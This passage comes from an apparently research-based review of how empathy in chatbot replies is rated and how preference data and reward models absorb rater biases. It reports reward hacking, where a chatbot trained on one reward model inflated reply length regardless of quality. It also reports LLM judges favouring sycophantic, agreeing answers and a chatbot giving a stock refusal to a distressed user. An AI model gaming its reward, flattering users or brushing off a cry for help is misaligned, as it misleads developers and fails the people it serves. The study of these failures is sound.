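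The researchers then tested which features went with higher empathy ratings from the online participants. They first had to combine features that tended to occur together, such as validation, reassurance, praise and active listening. This group predicted higher ratings for both the chatbot's and the physicians' replies. The combined features explained 62% of the variation in ratings of the physicians' replies but only 22% for the chatbot's. Wording, like length, may matter most when some replies are curt.

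Because Ruben and colleagues measured these features without changing them, and then combined them, their results can't show whether validation raises a rating more than reassurance does. To test that, researchers would have to add or remove one kind of sentence and leave the rest of the reply unchanged. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* cites a randomised experiment that comes closer, in which Sharma and colleagues (2023) gave some peer supporters an AI editor that suggested changes to their messages. These supporters' messages scored as more empathic than those written without the editor, and readers preferred them. Because the editor was assigned at random, its suggestions probably caused the difference. But they could alter several features at once, including how well a message responded to the problem, so this experiment doesn't show which feature has the largest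 effect either.

### The same words under an AI label

Authorship is easier to isolate than wording, because researchers can change the stated author without touching the text. Ruben and colleagues told some participants that a physician had written the reply they were reading and others that a chatbot had, whichever was true. These were the average empathy ratings:

| Actual author | Described as a physician's | Described as a chatbot's |
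|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The chatbot label lowered the rating by 0.35 points for the chatbot's text and 0.25 points for the physicians'. Who wrote the text affected the rating more than three times as much as the label did. Even when both authors were correctly identified, the chatbot's text was rated higher, at 3.30 compared with 2.58.

The size of the label effect is somewhat uncertain. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people but excluded those who failed an attention check, summarised the question wrongly or misremembered the stated author. Of the 1,454 who remained, 978 had read a reply labelled as a physician's and 476 had read one labelled as a chatbot's. If the exclusions caused this imbalance, the people left in the chatbot groups may not be comparable with those left in the physician groups.

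Other experiments have found an effect in the same direction. In a study by Yin and colleagues (2024), which Ruben and colleagues summarise, people who received a chatbot's response felt more heard than those who received a human's, as long as they didn't know the source. People who learned that a chatbot had written the response felt less heard than those who learned that a person had. These participants were recipients, so the label affects received empathy as well as onlookers' ratings. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* also cites Rubin and colleagues (2025) and Ovsyannikova and colleagues (2025) as finding that people perceive less empathy in a response they believe came from AI.

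The label effect may have lowered chatbots' scores even in the blinded comparisons. Evaluators in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* recognised nearly every chatbot reply, and recognising a chatbot may affect ratings the way a label does. If so, the chatbots' lead would have been larger with truly blind raters.

Whether the lower rating is a bias depends on what the rating is supposed to measure. If it is supposed to measure the reply, the label effect is an error, because the words and advice are the same under either label. The clearest case is a physician's reply that is rated lower when it is falsely labeled as AI. The label also lowered ratings of the information's quality by 0.25 points for the chatbot's text and 0.12 points for the physicians', although the information had not changed.

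If the rating measures whether someone feels understood, it matters who wrote the reply. A person who writes "I'm so sorry" is normally reporting a feeling and has spent some time and attention on the reply. A reader who learns that a model wrote it has reason to think that nobody had the feeling or spent the time. Barrett-Lennard's requirement that a helper first resonate with the other person supports this reading. The template study similarly suggests that AI's empathy may seem less credible because people believe that AI lacks emotions. On this view, ratings made with the AI label are better informed. Even the lower ratings for quality could be reasonable, because a layperson who can't check medical advice has to judge it partly by its source.

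These two readings predict different results. If readers are discounting claims of feeling, the label should hurt a reply full of sympathy more than a plain one. The chatbot's replies contained more validation and concern than the physicians', but the label's effect did not differ significantly between the two. The label also lowered trust by 0.36 points for both. This looks more like a general distrust of AI than an objection to insincere sympathy. The evidence is indirect, though, because the two sets of replies differed in many other ways. Distrust can also be justified if readers have good reason to think chatbots make mistakes.

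A uniform penalty for the AI label would matter little for training when raters compare two replies that they know came from a chatbot, because it would lower both scores equally and cancel out in the Bradley-Terry formula. A penalty specific to sympathetic phrases would not cancel out, since one reply may contain more of them than the other. Raters who imagined a human author would then choose more effusive replies than users want, because users know they are talking to a machine.

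### Remaining explanations

The evidence rules out some simple accounts of why chatbots score highly for empathy, but it leaves others untested:

| Explanation | Standing | What would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The replies are longer | Ruled out as a complete explanation | Padding a reply without adding help |
| The human replies are curt | Supported by correlations | Lengthening short replies in steps |
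| Readers favour a known author | Ruled out, since the AI label lowers scores | No further test of the direction needed |
| The replies contain more validation or reassurance | Plausible, but supported only by correlations | Adding or removing one kind of sentence |
| The replies follow a popular formula | Untested in the template study | Comparing otherwise similar replies that do and don't follow it |
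| The replies show better understanding | Not separated from wording | Changing the understanding and keeping the wording |

The experiment in the last row would be the most informative for developers. Researchers could write two equally long and equally sympathetic replies to the woman with the scan. One would recognise that she doesn't yet know whether she has cancer, and the other would console her as if she had already been diagnosed. If raters gave both the same score, the rating would fail the second test in the most important way. A reward model trained on it could then learn to reward sympathy, and perhaps length, without learning to tell a reply that read her message correctly from one that misread it.

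## Ratings by the person in the conversation and by onlookers

The raters in the experiments on length and wording mostly judged single replies written to someone else. A user in a conversation has more evidence. If the woman with the scan wrote back to the chatbot, she could see from its next reply whether it had understood her, and correct it if it hadn't. Some researchers have also had outsiders judge the same exchanges, which allows a direct check on the first validity test.

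### Conversations that users rated themselves

In *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), 109 employees of a large technology company took their own tasks and problems to a chatbot over about four weeks. They rated 695 conversations, which averaged ten turns. About 44% of the conversations concerned information tasks such as writing or learning a skill, 26% trouble at work, and 30% personal matters. Each employee used one of four chatbots, built on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2, without knowing which.

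After each conversation, the employees rated the chatbot's replies from "very poor" to "very good" on seven dimensions: whether the chatbot understood their feelings, understood their point of view, responded appropriately, showed concern, showed interest, considered their circumstances and remembered what they had told it. They then rated the whole conversation on the same dimensions.

Reply length had no significant effect on the ratings of single replies or of whole conversations. Llama's replies averaged 1,827 characters and GPT-3.5's averaged 651, yet users' ratings of the two did not differ significantly. Length sometimes counted against a chatbot. One user asked for a short introductory blurb and got a five-paragraph email, complained, got another five-paragraph email and gave up.

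So it is too simple to say that people reward long text, but the result doesn't contradict the blinded comparisons. The physicians' replies on Reddit averaged 52 words, whereas even GPT-3.5's replies in *SENSE-7* were roughly 110 words long. If length matters mainly when a reply is curt, it should matter little among replies as long as those in *SENSE-7*. Unlike contractors, the users also had no second reply to make the first look short, and they could ask for more.

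A smaller study found a similar result. In *Large Language Model-Powered Conversational Agent Delivering Problem-Solving Therapy (PST) for Family Caregivers* (Wang, Carrington and colleagues, 2025), 28 family caregivers each discussed their difficulties with four chatbots. The correlation between words per turn and the caregivers' empathy ratings was 0.17. With about 110 ratings, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly zero to 0.35, so the study can't rule out a modest effect.

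In *SENSE-7*, conversations with at least one poor reply scored 0.66 points lower overall on a five-point scale, after adjustment for the chatbot, the topic and the user's characteristics. Length had a far smaller effect. Preference data about single replies does not capture such effects.

### Seven ratings or one

The seven dimensions were so consistent that users may have given one general verdict seven times. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items of a questionnaire rise and fall together, was 0.96 for single replies and 0.94 for whole conversations. For seven items,

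α = 7r / (1 + 6r)

where r is the average correlation between two items. An alpha of 0.96 implies that any two dimensions correlated at about 0.78, although noticing a feeling and remembering a detail are quite different skills.

Users distinguished more between dimensions when something went wrong. Of the replies they rated on all seven dimensions, 12.7% got at least one poor rating, and 8.4% got both a poor rating and a good one. Users therefore also praised about two thirds of the replies they criticised, which a single thumbs-down would not have recorded.

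Users' ratings of overall empathy correlated at 0.62 with whether they felt they had succeeded at their task, and at 0.60 with whether they would use the chatbot for it again. This could mean that helping is a large part of what users call empathy. They ranked understanding their perspective as the most important dimension, and one said that "answering a question incorrectly but with emotion isn't helpful". But the same person gave both ratings within minutes, so these correlations are weak evidence of criterion validity.

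Suh and colleagues gave one of the four chatbots, which ran on GPT-4, an added instruction to be more empathic, based on the seven dimensions. Users rated it 0.35 points higher than GPT-4 without the instruction. It may have listened better, or it may only have displayed more of what the questionnaire measured. Either way, developers can raise users' ratings by designing a chatbot around the questionnaire, just as they can raise onlookers' ratings.

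### Recipients and onlookers judging the same exchange

Yin, Jia and Wakslak's *AI can help people feel heard* (2024) is the source of exchanges in which people described a difficult situation and received a written reply. Both these people and outside annotators rated the replies. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, by Kumar and colleagues, had three communication experts rate the replies in 50 of these exchanges, all written by people. It compared all the raters' answers to six questions, such as whether the person felt understood, validated and cared for.

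The measure of agreement was weighted kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and large disagreements count more than small ones. The typical (median) agreement with recipients was 0.33 for the ordinary annotators and only 0.11 for the experts. It would be easy to conclude that expertise makes people worse at judging how a reply feels. However, weighted kappa also penalises strictness:

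κ = 2 r s₁ s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + d²)

Here r is the correlation between the two sets of ratings, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and d is the difference between their averages. Suppose both standard deviations are 1.5 points and the correlation is 0.4. Kappa is 0.40 if the averages are equal, but it falls to 0.21 if one group rates two points lower on average, even though the two groups rank the replies just as similarly.

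The recipients mostly gave 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, and the annotators were also more generous than the experts. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the annotators came closer to the recipients because both groups scored generously, rather than because they shared an insight. A rater's overall strictness hardly matters for training, because a reward model learns only from the differences between replies. The correlation is therefore more useful to a developer than kappa. It can't be lower than a positive kappa, but it could be much higher.

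For *Empathic Conversations*, Omitaomu, Tafreshi and colleagues (2022) paired up 75 crowdworkers for 500 typed conversations about distressing news stories. Afterwards, each worker rated their partner's empathy from 1 to 7. Crowdworkers also labelled the empathy in every message, and these labels correlated at only 0.13 with the partners' ratings.

Noise in the labels explains a little of the low correlation. The labellers agreed only weakly with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement). If one label has a reliability of roughly 0.27, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.53, and correcting for this raises the correlation only to 0.18. A more serious problem is that neither partner was the person in trouble. A high rating meant that the partner seemed to care about the people in the news, which is different from making the rater feel understood.

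The number of words a worker wrote barely correlated with the partner's rating (0.07), but pronoun use correlated with it at 0.47. Omitaomu and colleagues connect the latter correlation with workers who related the story to their own lives. The chatbots in the template study hardly ever wrote about experiences of their own, and could not have done so truthfully.

Recipients and onlookers sometimes disagree because only the recipient knows what they meant. One *SENSE-7* user opened with "simple steps to adopt", meaning a kinder but firmer style of leadership, and the chatbot replied about adopting a child. The same user also marked the chatbot down for not including videos, which they had never requested. An onlooker could not have known about either wish, so when the two ratings differ, the onlooker is not always mistaken. A chatbot cannot learn to guess every unspoken wish from such ratings,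 but it might learn to ask a question when a message is ambiguous.

### LLM judges and the experts they match

Developers increasingly use LLM judges because human raters are slow and expensive. Kumar and colleagues tested three LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 200 conversations, 50 from each of four datasets. Each dataset had its own set of questions about empathy, called a framework, and the four frameworks had 21 questions in all. The next table gives the weighted kappas for some of these questions, with Gemini as the judge.

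| Question about the reply | Experts with one another | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it encourage the person to say more? | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Does it give practical advice? | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Would it make the person feel understood? | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Does it communicate understanding? | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Does it dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
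| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Experts agreed most about features visible in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice, and agreed poorly about whether a reply communicated understanding, which is more central to empathy. The frameworks were part of the problem. The one from the Empathetic Dialogues dataset consists of a single broad question about empathy and had the lowest average agreement among experts (0.41). In the framework that came with Yin and colleagues' data, eight of the nine questions overlapped so much that the experts' answers to them were largely redundant.

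Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48% of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the supporter had validated the person's emotions or shown understanding. However, participants in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* reliably identified responses that met criteria like the experts' as more empathic. Laypeople may be better at comparing two clearly different replies than at using a five-point scale.

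The LLM judges' one conspicuous failure was also on dismissiveness. None of the three models reached a kappa above 0.17 with the experts under either of two ways of prompting. Dismissive replies may have been rare, which tends to lower kappa, but the experts reached 0.49 with one another on the same conversations. The gap is worrying for high-stakes use, because dismissing what someone has confided is among the worst things a reply can do.

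Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) says that AI models judge empathy almost as well as experts and much better than non-experts. That is fair if the experts' standard is the right one, but the comparison was somewhat uneven. The models' prompt included several pages of guidance on empathic communication and three examples with expert scores, while the crowdworkers got at most an hour of training. Part of the models' advantage therefore came from being told what the experts look for.

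The guidance also favors a particular style of support, which is to validate feelings before solving problems, repeat the person's own words and ask permission before giving advice. Under this guidance, suggesting a therapist to someone who has just said they are overwhelmed is offering a fix too soon. This is sensible advice for a friend listening to a complaint about work, but a person in a suicidal crisis may need an early referral.

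An LLM judge measures expressed empathy no matter how closely it matches the experts, because it rates the same transcript and scores well by agreeing with their ratings. If the experts agree with recipients at 0.11, a judge that copied the experts perfectly would also agree with recipients at 0.11.

In the more relevant test, Suh and colleagues gave GPT-4o 672 of the *SENSE-7* conversations and asked it to estimate the users' own ratings. The rank correlation was 0.37, about the same as the correlation between trained clinicians' and patients' ratings in the English consultations (0.35). GPT-4o matched the user's rating on the five-level scale in 48.7% of conversations, while answering "very good" every time would have matched it in 47%. It came within one level in 96%, which Suh and colleagues call strong, but answering "good" every time would have done so in 97%, because users rated 652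 of the 672 conversations neutral or better. GPT-4o could partly predict which conversations users rated higher, but it had almost no ability to identify the ones that had gone badly.

An older kind of automatic judge was worse at matching the caregivers' ratings. Wang and colleagues scored the chatbots with a classifier trained on EPITOME's three components and asked the caregivers to rate the same three. On a scale from 0 to 2, the caregivers gave the chatbots between 1.68 and 1.89 for accurately reflecting their feelings and experiences, while the classifier gave all four chatbots almost zero. The classifier also gave its lowest score for exploring feelings to the chatbot that caregivers had rated highest for it, although the differences between the caregivers' ratings were too small to be reliable. The classifier was trained on single replies to online posts, so its training data did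 not include conversations like these, which ran to eight or more turns.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may well predict users' ratings better. But they still lack any information about the user that isn't in the transcript, unless the developer provides it.

### Raters who imagine being the recipient

A rater who imagines being addressed falls between an onlooker and a real recipient. In *Empathy on Demand*, Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) showed each of 431 online participants one of six abusive comments, ranging from "You're an idiot" to "You deserve to die". The participants imagined that a stranger had posted the comment to them on social media and that they had asked for support. They then rated three replies, one each from GPT-4o, a layperson and a mental health professional.

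On a seven-point scale, participants felt more heard by GPT-4o (5.43) than by the laypeople (4.39) or the professionals (4.15). They also felt better able to cope after GPT-4o's replies (5.45, against 3.96 and 3.83). Ratings from the 239 participants who had been harassed online followed the same pattern.

This design gets closer to received empathy than a contractor's comparison, because raters judge how the reply makes them feel. But even the participants who had been harassed were still proxy raters, since nobody had just told them that they deserved to die. The professionals were also at a disadvantage because they had to advise an unknown patient in one short message, when in practice they could have asked questions first.

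The coping result is less impressive than it sounds, because participants could agree that a reply contained a plan without being any better able to deal with harassment. One question was whether the reply helped the participant make a plan of action. Replies from the four language models in the first part of the study contained an average of 5.6 coping strategies, compared with 1.3 in people's replies.

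Length did not significantly predict the ratings in this study either, and controlling for it did not change the results. However, Bergner and colleagues deliberately chose replies of typical length for each source. Because GPT-4o's replies were nearly always the longer ones and there were only 54 replies in total, statistical adjustment can do little to separate the effect of length from that of authorship.

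The study also had GPT-4o score a much larger set of replies for three qualities that participants also rated, on scales from 1 to 7. The size of the same gap differs between the LLM's scores and the human ratings.

| Quality | Models' lead over professionals, scored by GPT-4o | GPT-4o's lead over professionals, scored by participants |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the person's perspective | 3.22 | 0.72 |
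| Validating emotions | 3.48 | 1.18 |
| Pointing towards action | 4.08 | 1.61 |

Both the participants and GPT-4o favoured the models over the professionals, but the models' lead was between two and a half and four and a half times as large in GPT-4o's scores. The comparison is rough, since the participants answered several questions per quality and saw only a selection of the replies. GPT-4o also scored some of its own replies. Still, GPT-4o rated the professionals' replies as nearly devoid of empathy, while people who imagined receiving them rated them around the middle of the scale.

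### Limits of the recipient's own rating

Recipients have information that nobody else has. One *SENSE-7* user, distressed about suing a sister, received a stock reply saying that the chatbot couldn't help and that it was important to talk to a professional. An onlooker with a safety checklist might have approved it. The user agreed with the recommendation but felt that a cry for help had been refused, and said that a reply shouldn't begin that way. A developer who collected only onlookers' judgements could easily have missed the user's reaction.

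But a recipient's rating describes one moment. The woman with the scan can report on Tuesday night that a reply comforted her, and she can't yet know whether it prepared her for Thursday. She may also like a reply because it agrees with her, or feel better just from putting her fear into words. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites research in which people benefited emotionally and psychologically from disclosing their emotions over a 25-minute conversation, whether they believed they were talking to a person or an AI. A user who feels such relief may credit it to the chatbot's empathy.

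Ratings also depend on who gives them. In the *SENSE-7* analysis, about a fifth of the variation in overall empathy ratings came from lasting differences between users that neither their measured characteristics nor the conversations explained. Some people rate more generously than others, so a 4 from a generous user may reflect less perceived empathy than a 3 from a strict one.

A high rating also doesn't show that people want what they rated. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found that people's choices can differ from their ratings. Most earlier studies assigned people to a human or an AI, so they could not have found this difference.

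The people in these studies were also unlike the users for whom a bad reply is most dangerous. The *SENSE-7* employees earned between $50 and $100 in gift cards for conversations of five to ten minutes, often about work. The caregivers had real burdens, but they were also paid, and most stopped at the minimum of eight turns. Only 20 of the 672 *SENSE-7* conversations that GPT-4o judged had an average rating of poor or very poor. A developer would have very few examples of conversations that felt like failures to the user, and probably none from a user in crisis, who may close the window without rating anything.

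## How preference data and reward models absorb rating biases

A reward model trained on people's choices can learn to favor any feature that raters like for its own sake. It can also learn to favor features that the raters did not, because it learns from whatever distinguishes the winning replies from the losing ones. A developer who wants to fix an effusive chatbot needs to know which has happened. Better raters or clearer instructions can help if the bias came from the raters, but they may do little if the reward model added it.

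### A small taste for length

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose raters compare two replies that show equal understanding of the user, and 60% choose the longer one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting reward for the longer reply is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If each extra point of understanding adds 0.8 to the reward, then being longer adds as much as 0.41/0.8, or about half a point of understanding. A short reply that shows half a point more understanding therefore only ties with the long one. A short reply that shows a full point more wins 60% of comparisons, instead of the 69% it would win if raters had no preference for length.

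Training makes the effect much larger. The ideal solution weights each reply by e^(βr), where a higher β means a weaker penalty on drift, so the bonus multiplies the odds of the longer reply by 1.5^β. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either reply before training, it would afterwards give the longer one 88% of the time at a β of 5 and 98% at a β of 10, although only 60% of raters preferred it.

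The reward model may also extrapolate to replies longer than any the raters judged. If the longer replies in the data had 100 extra words and the reward model learned a fixed bonus per word, a reply with 400 extra words would gain 1.62, as much as two points of understanding.

### Choosing the top-rated reply

A second invented example shows how much a user gains when a developer selects replies by their ratings. Suppose a chatbot drafts 16 replies to the same message and the developer keeps the one with the highest empathy rating. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The benefit to the user depends on how closely ratings track received empathy:

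expected gain in received empathy = correlation × expected gain in rating

Received empathy rises by 0.88 standard deviations with a correlation of 0.5, and by 0.44 with a correlation of 0.25. The lower correlation is closer to the 0.22 expected between a single clinician's score and patients' scores in the English consultations. Those scores came from different consultations, however, and the correlation among 16 replies to one message could be higher or lower.

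This calculation assumes that the 16 replies are independent draws and that ratings and received empathy are jointly normal, which makes the relationship between them linear even for the most highly rated replies. Under these assumptions, harder selection always helps the user if the correlation is positive, though received empathy rises less than the ratings do.

Received empathy can fall if the line bends. Among ordinary replies, a higher rating may usually mean more understanding, while the very highest ratings go to effusive replies that the recipient finds hollow. To illustrate, let z be a reply's rating in standard deviations from the mean, and suppose that

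expected received empathy = 0.5z − 0.15(z² − 1)

Random variation around this curve brings the standard deviation of received empathy to 1. The correlation between rating and received empathy across all replies is then exactly 0.5, as with the straight line, but selection gives very different results.

| Replies to choose from | Gain in rating | Gain in received empathy, straight line | Gain in received empathy, curve |
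|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | −0.16 |

The top-rated of 10,000 replies would leave the user feeling less understood than a reply picked at random. Measuring only the correlation between ratings and recipients' reactions among ordinary replies would not reveal this. Researchers would have to collect recipients' reactions to replies with extreme ratings, which are rare until someone trains a model to produce them.

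### Weak traces in the raw data

Real preference data doesn't necessarily show a strong preference for length or warmth. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, examined HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of about 169,000 pairs of replies. The chosen replies averaged only 16 characters longer than the rejected ones (956 against 940). Preference had almost no correlation with a reply's positive sentiment (0.017) or politeness markers (−0.007).

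One pair concerned a person who said they felt much better when drunk. The chosen reply suggested they were using alcohol to calm down and proposed deep breaths or mindfulness instead. The rejected reply began by expressing gladness that they were enjoying their alcohol intake. At least in this case, the rater preferred the less validating reply.

The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Most pairs barely differed in length, so raters had little chance to show a preference for it. Raters could also have favored politeness in some conversations and disliked it in others, and these effects could cancel out in the overall correlation. Each entry in the dataset also repeats the whole conversation before the final reply. Oprea and Bâra report refusals in about 72% of both chosen and rejected replies, a rate so high that they may have measured this shared text too. If so,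 the shared text would have hidden real differences between the final replies.

Oprea and Bâra also found that such features help predict preferences. Using text alone, the best of their ten models reached a ROC-AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding only length raised this to 0.77, and adding only a toxicity score raised it to 0.80. Adding both, along with a refusal indicator and the reply's similarity to the prompt, raised it to 0.84. They attribute the improvement to interactions between features that look weak separately. However, they added features only one at a time or all together, so their tests don't show which combinations matter. A developer therefore can't conclude from a feature's weak average effect that a reward model will ignore it.

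### Padding, lists and flattery under controlled conditions

A better way to find a bias is to change one feature of a reply and see whether its score changes. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Both versions were therefore rewrites that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores of four open reward models. The judges were online workers, except for vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves because the questions were technical.

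The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The next table shows how often the models and the human majority each chose the version with the exaggerated feature.

| Feature | People | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| List formatting | About 90% | 90% |
| Length | 34% | 60% |
| Jargon | 21% | 48% |
| Vagueness | Much less often than the models | About 61% |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Less often than people |

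People clearly prefer lists, and the reward models reproduced that preference. The preference for length mostly came from the models. GPT-4o had to lengthen each answer without changing anything else, so the extra words were close to padding, and people usually rejected them. This suggests that raters who favour long replies may be responding to what the extra words contain. The blinded comparisons of chatbots and clinicians did not include a test like this. However, the questions in this test were ordinary, and people may be more tolerant of extra words when they are upset.

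The sycophancy result is the most relevant to empathy because the rewritten answers validated the user's view and mirrored their language. Reward models chose these answers no more often than people did, but three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose them much more often, in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs. A developer who replaces human raters with an LLM judge may therefore introduce a bias toward agreement that the human raters didn't have. The users in these pairs were expressing opinions, for example that modern art is lazy, so it is unclear whether the same would happen with someone in distress.

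Some of the 39.4% comes from disagreement among people. Where there was a majority, the published agreement rates imply that all three judges agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs, compared with the 25% expected from three coin tosses. The judges could also vote for a tie, which makes unanimity rarer, but many of these majorities evidently could have changed with a different third judge, and a reward model can't match a preference that unstable. People's dislike of jargon was clearer, but the reward models still conflicted with the majority in more than half of the jargon pairs. Random choices made at the rates in the table would have conflicted with it in about 49%.

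Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 examples from the data used to train all four reward models. When only one reply in a pair used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The researchers suggest that reward models turn such slight imbalances into strong preferences.

For jargon, confounding in the training data is at least as good an explanation. The reward models chose jargon about half the time, much as the raters in the training data had. People rejected it only when the researchers isolated it from other features of the replies. In ordinary data, a technical reply is often also more knowledgeable, so raters' choices don't reveal that they dislike the jargon itself. A reward model that fits those choices accurately therefore won't learn that dislike. The same could happen with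 empathy if sympathetic phrases usually accompany real understanding in the training pairs. Even raters who cared only about understanding would then teach the reward model to score the phrases highly.

### Values inherited from the base model

Some of a reward model's preferences don't come from the ratings. Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model further on preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of base model affects the scores. They had ten leading reward models, built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, score one-word answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

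Psychologists distinguish words about communion, or relationships with others (love, family, friends), from words about agency, or the pursuit of one's own goals (success, freedom, ability). Gemma-based reward models ranked communion words higher than Llama-based ones did, while Llama-based models ranked agency words higher, with medium-sized differences (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). Among the ten answers each Gemma-based model scored highest, an average of five were communion words and none were agency words. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. In earlier work with the same method, a Gemma-based reward model scored variants of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

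Christian and colleagues found the same contrast in the base models before any preference training. They then trained new reward models from both bases with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed open. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to bring the two reward models close together. Two reward models from another group still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 preferences, though that group used a training method designed to preserve more of the base model. Reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and 100,000 pairs did not close that gap.

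Two developers could train reward models on identical ratings and still get models that score the language of relationships differently. Collecting ratings from recipients instead of onlookers wouldn't remove this difference, and empathy datasets are often far smaller than 100,000 pairs. However, a one-word answer about the greatest thing ever is very different from a reply to a frightened patient. Christian and colleagues cite evidence that the pattern extends to somewhat longer answers, but they did not test emotional conversations.

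Reward models do not always favour warm replies. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer questions that touch on people's values, such as whether family is important, and then rewrite the answers in contrasting styles. Given no information about the user, the two reward models and four LLM judges in the study tended to choose cold or formal versions over warm ones. Most also favoured verbose answers. Ghate and colleagues suggest that the professional tone of the models' training data may be responsible.

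In emotional conversations, the same kind of reward model can have the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues, who developed the PERM reward, also trained their chatbot with Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose reward model, for comparison, using a dataset of conversations about emotional situations. An LLM judge's average score for the chatbot's warmth rose from 10.4 to 11.6 out of 20, or about 12%, while its score for depth of insight rose by only about 6%. With PERM, the increases were 22% and 15%. Warmth improved more than any other quality under both rewards, even though PERM explicitly rewards understanding. The size of these gains is uncertain because the LLM judge may be biased toward warm language. Still, training a chatbot on emotional conversations may make it warmer even if the developer never mentions empathy.

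### A reward model built for empathy

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, tried to avoid several of these problems when they trained a companion chatbot for the company NatureSelect. They rejected the usual method of having outsiders rate replies, because they expected outsiders to judge by their own tastes instead of the user's. They argue that a reply one user finds natural and engaging might seem intrusive to a more guarded user.

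The researchers started with dialogues that human annotators had already worked on. Gemini 2.5 Pro inferred from each dialogue what the user was like and needed, then wrote five replies and graded them from 1 to 5, with reasons. The dialogue's original annotator checked the results. Gemini also improved the weaker replies until it had a "golden" version, which the researchers paired with lower-graded replies as preference data. The annotators knew the conversations better than a contractor would, but they were checking grades that a model had already assigned, and people tend to accept a plausible answer put in front of them.

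The researchers used these pairs to train an empathy judge, a language model that writes out its reasoning before choosing the better of two replies. To see what their reward design contributed, they also trained a version that they rewarded only for correct verdicts. That version's reward soon levelled off, and then its accuracy on examples held out from training fell. It had learned to exploit stylistic quirks, and its reasoning had become fragile.

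The full design guards against this by multiplying two scores:

reward = quality of reasoning (from 0 to 1) × verdict (1 if right, 0 if wrong)

The quality score depends on how many key steps the written reasoning includes and whether it follows instructions. A correct verdict with poor reasoning receives little reward, and a wrong verdict receives none, even if the reasoning is good. With this reward, accuracy on the held-out examples kept improving. The experiment shows that an empathy judge can overfit its training pairs. It covered only the judge's training, so it does not show that users received worse replies.

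For comparison with their own judge, Zhang and colleagues trained WorldPM, a conventional reward model that gives each reply a single number, on the same pairs. WorldPM identified the better reply in 98% of test pairs, while their judge managed 93% on a stricter test that required the right answer with the replies shown in both orders. But when they used WorldPM to train the chatbot, its replies grew to the maximum allowed length within a few steps, whatever their quality. The researchers traced this to their data, in which the chosen replies were typically longer than the rejected ones. A manual check confirmed that longer replies often were better, so WorldPM had learned a real correlation but given it far too much weight.

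This failure is an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form. Zhang and colleagues delayed the problem by having WorldPM compare each reply with a fixed reference reply instead of scoring it alone. Replies then began to grow sharply longer after about 4,000 training samples instead of 3,000. Replacing the continuous score with a simple win or loss delayed this further. With their own judge, which used both methods, reply length did not spike.

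Accuracy on test pairs was also a poor guide to whether another of their judges would be useful for training. This judge was given only the reply, not the conversation, and scored how human it sounded. It was right about 91% of the time even on examples chosen to be difficult, but a chatbot trained on it learned to sound natural while ignoring the logic of the conversation. A version that was also given the conversation was right on only 31% of the difficult examples, yet it was the only one the researchers could use for training.

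### Removing one bias at a time

Developers can try to train a known bias out of a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither reply had a given feature, and had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing reply. From the new pairs, the reward model learned that a padded reply, for example, can lose. Training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature reduced the average rate of conflict with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5% and hardly changed the reward models' scores on a standard benchmark.

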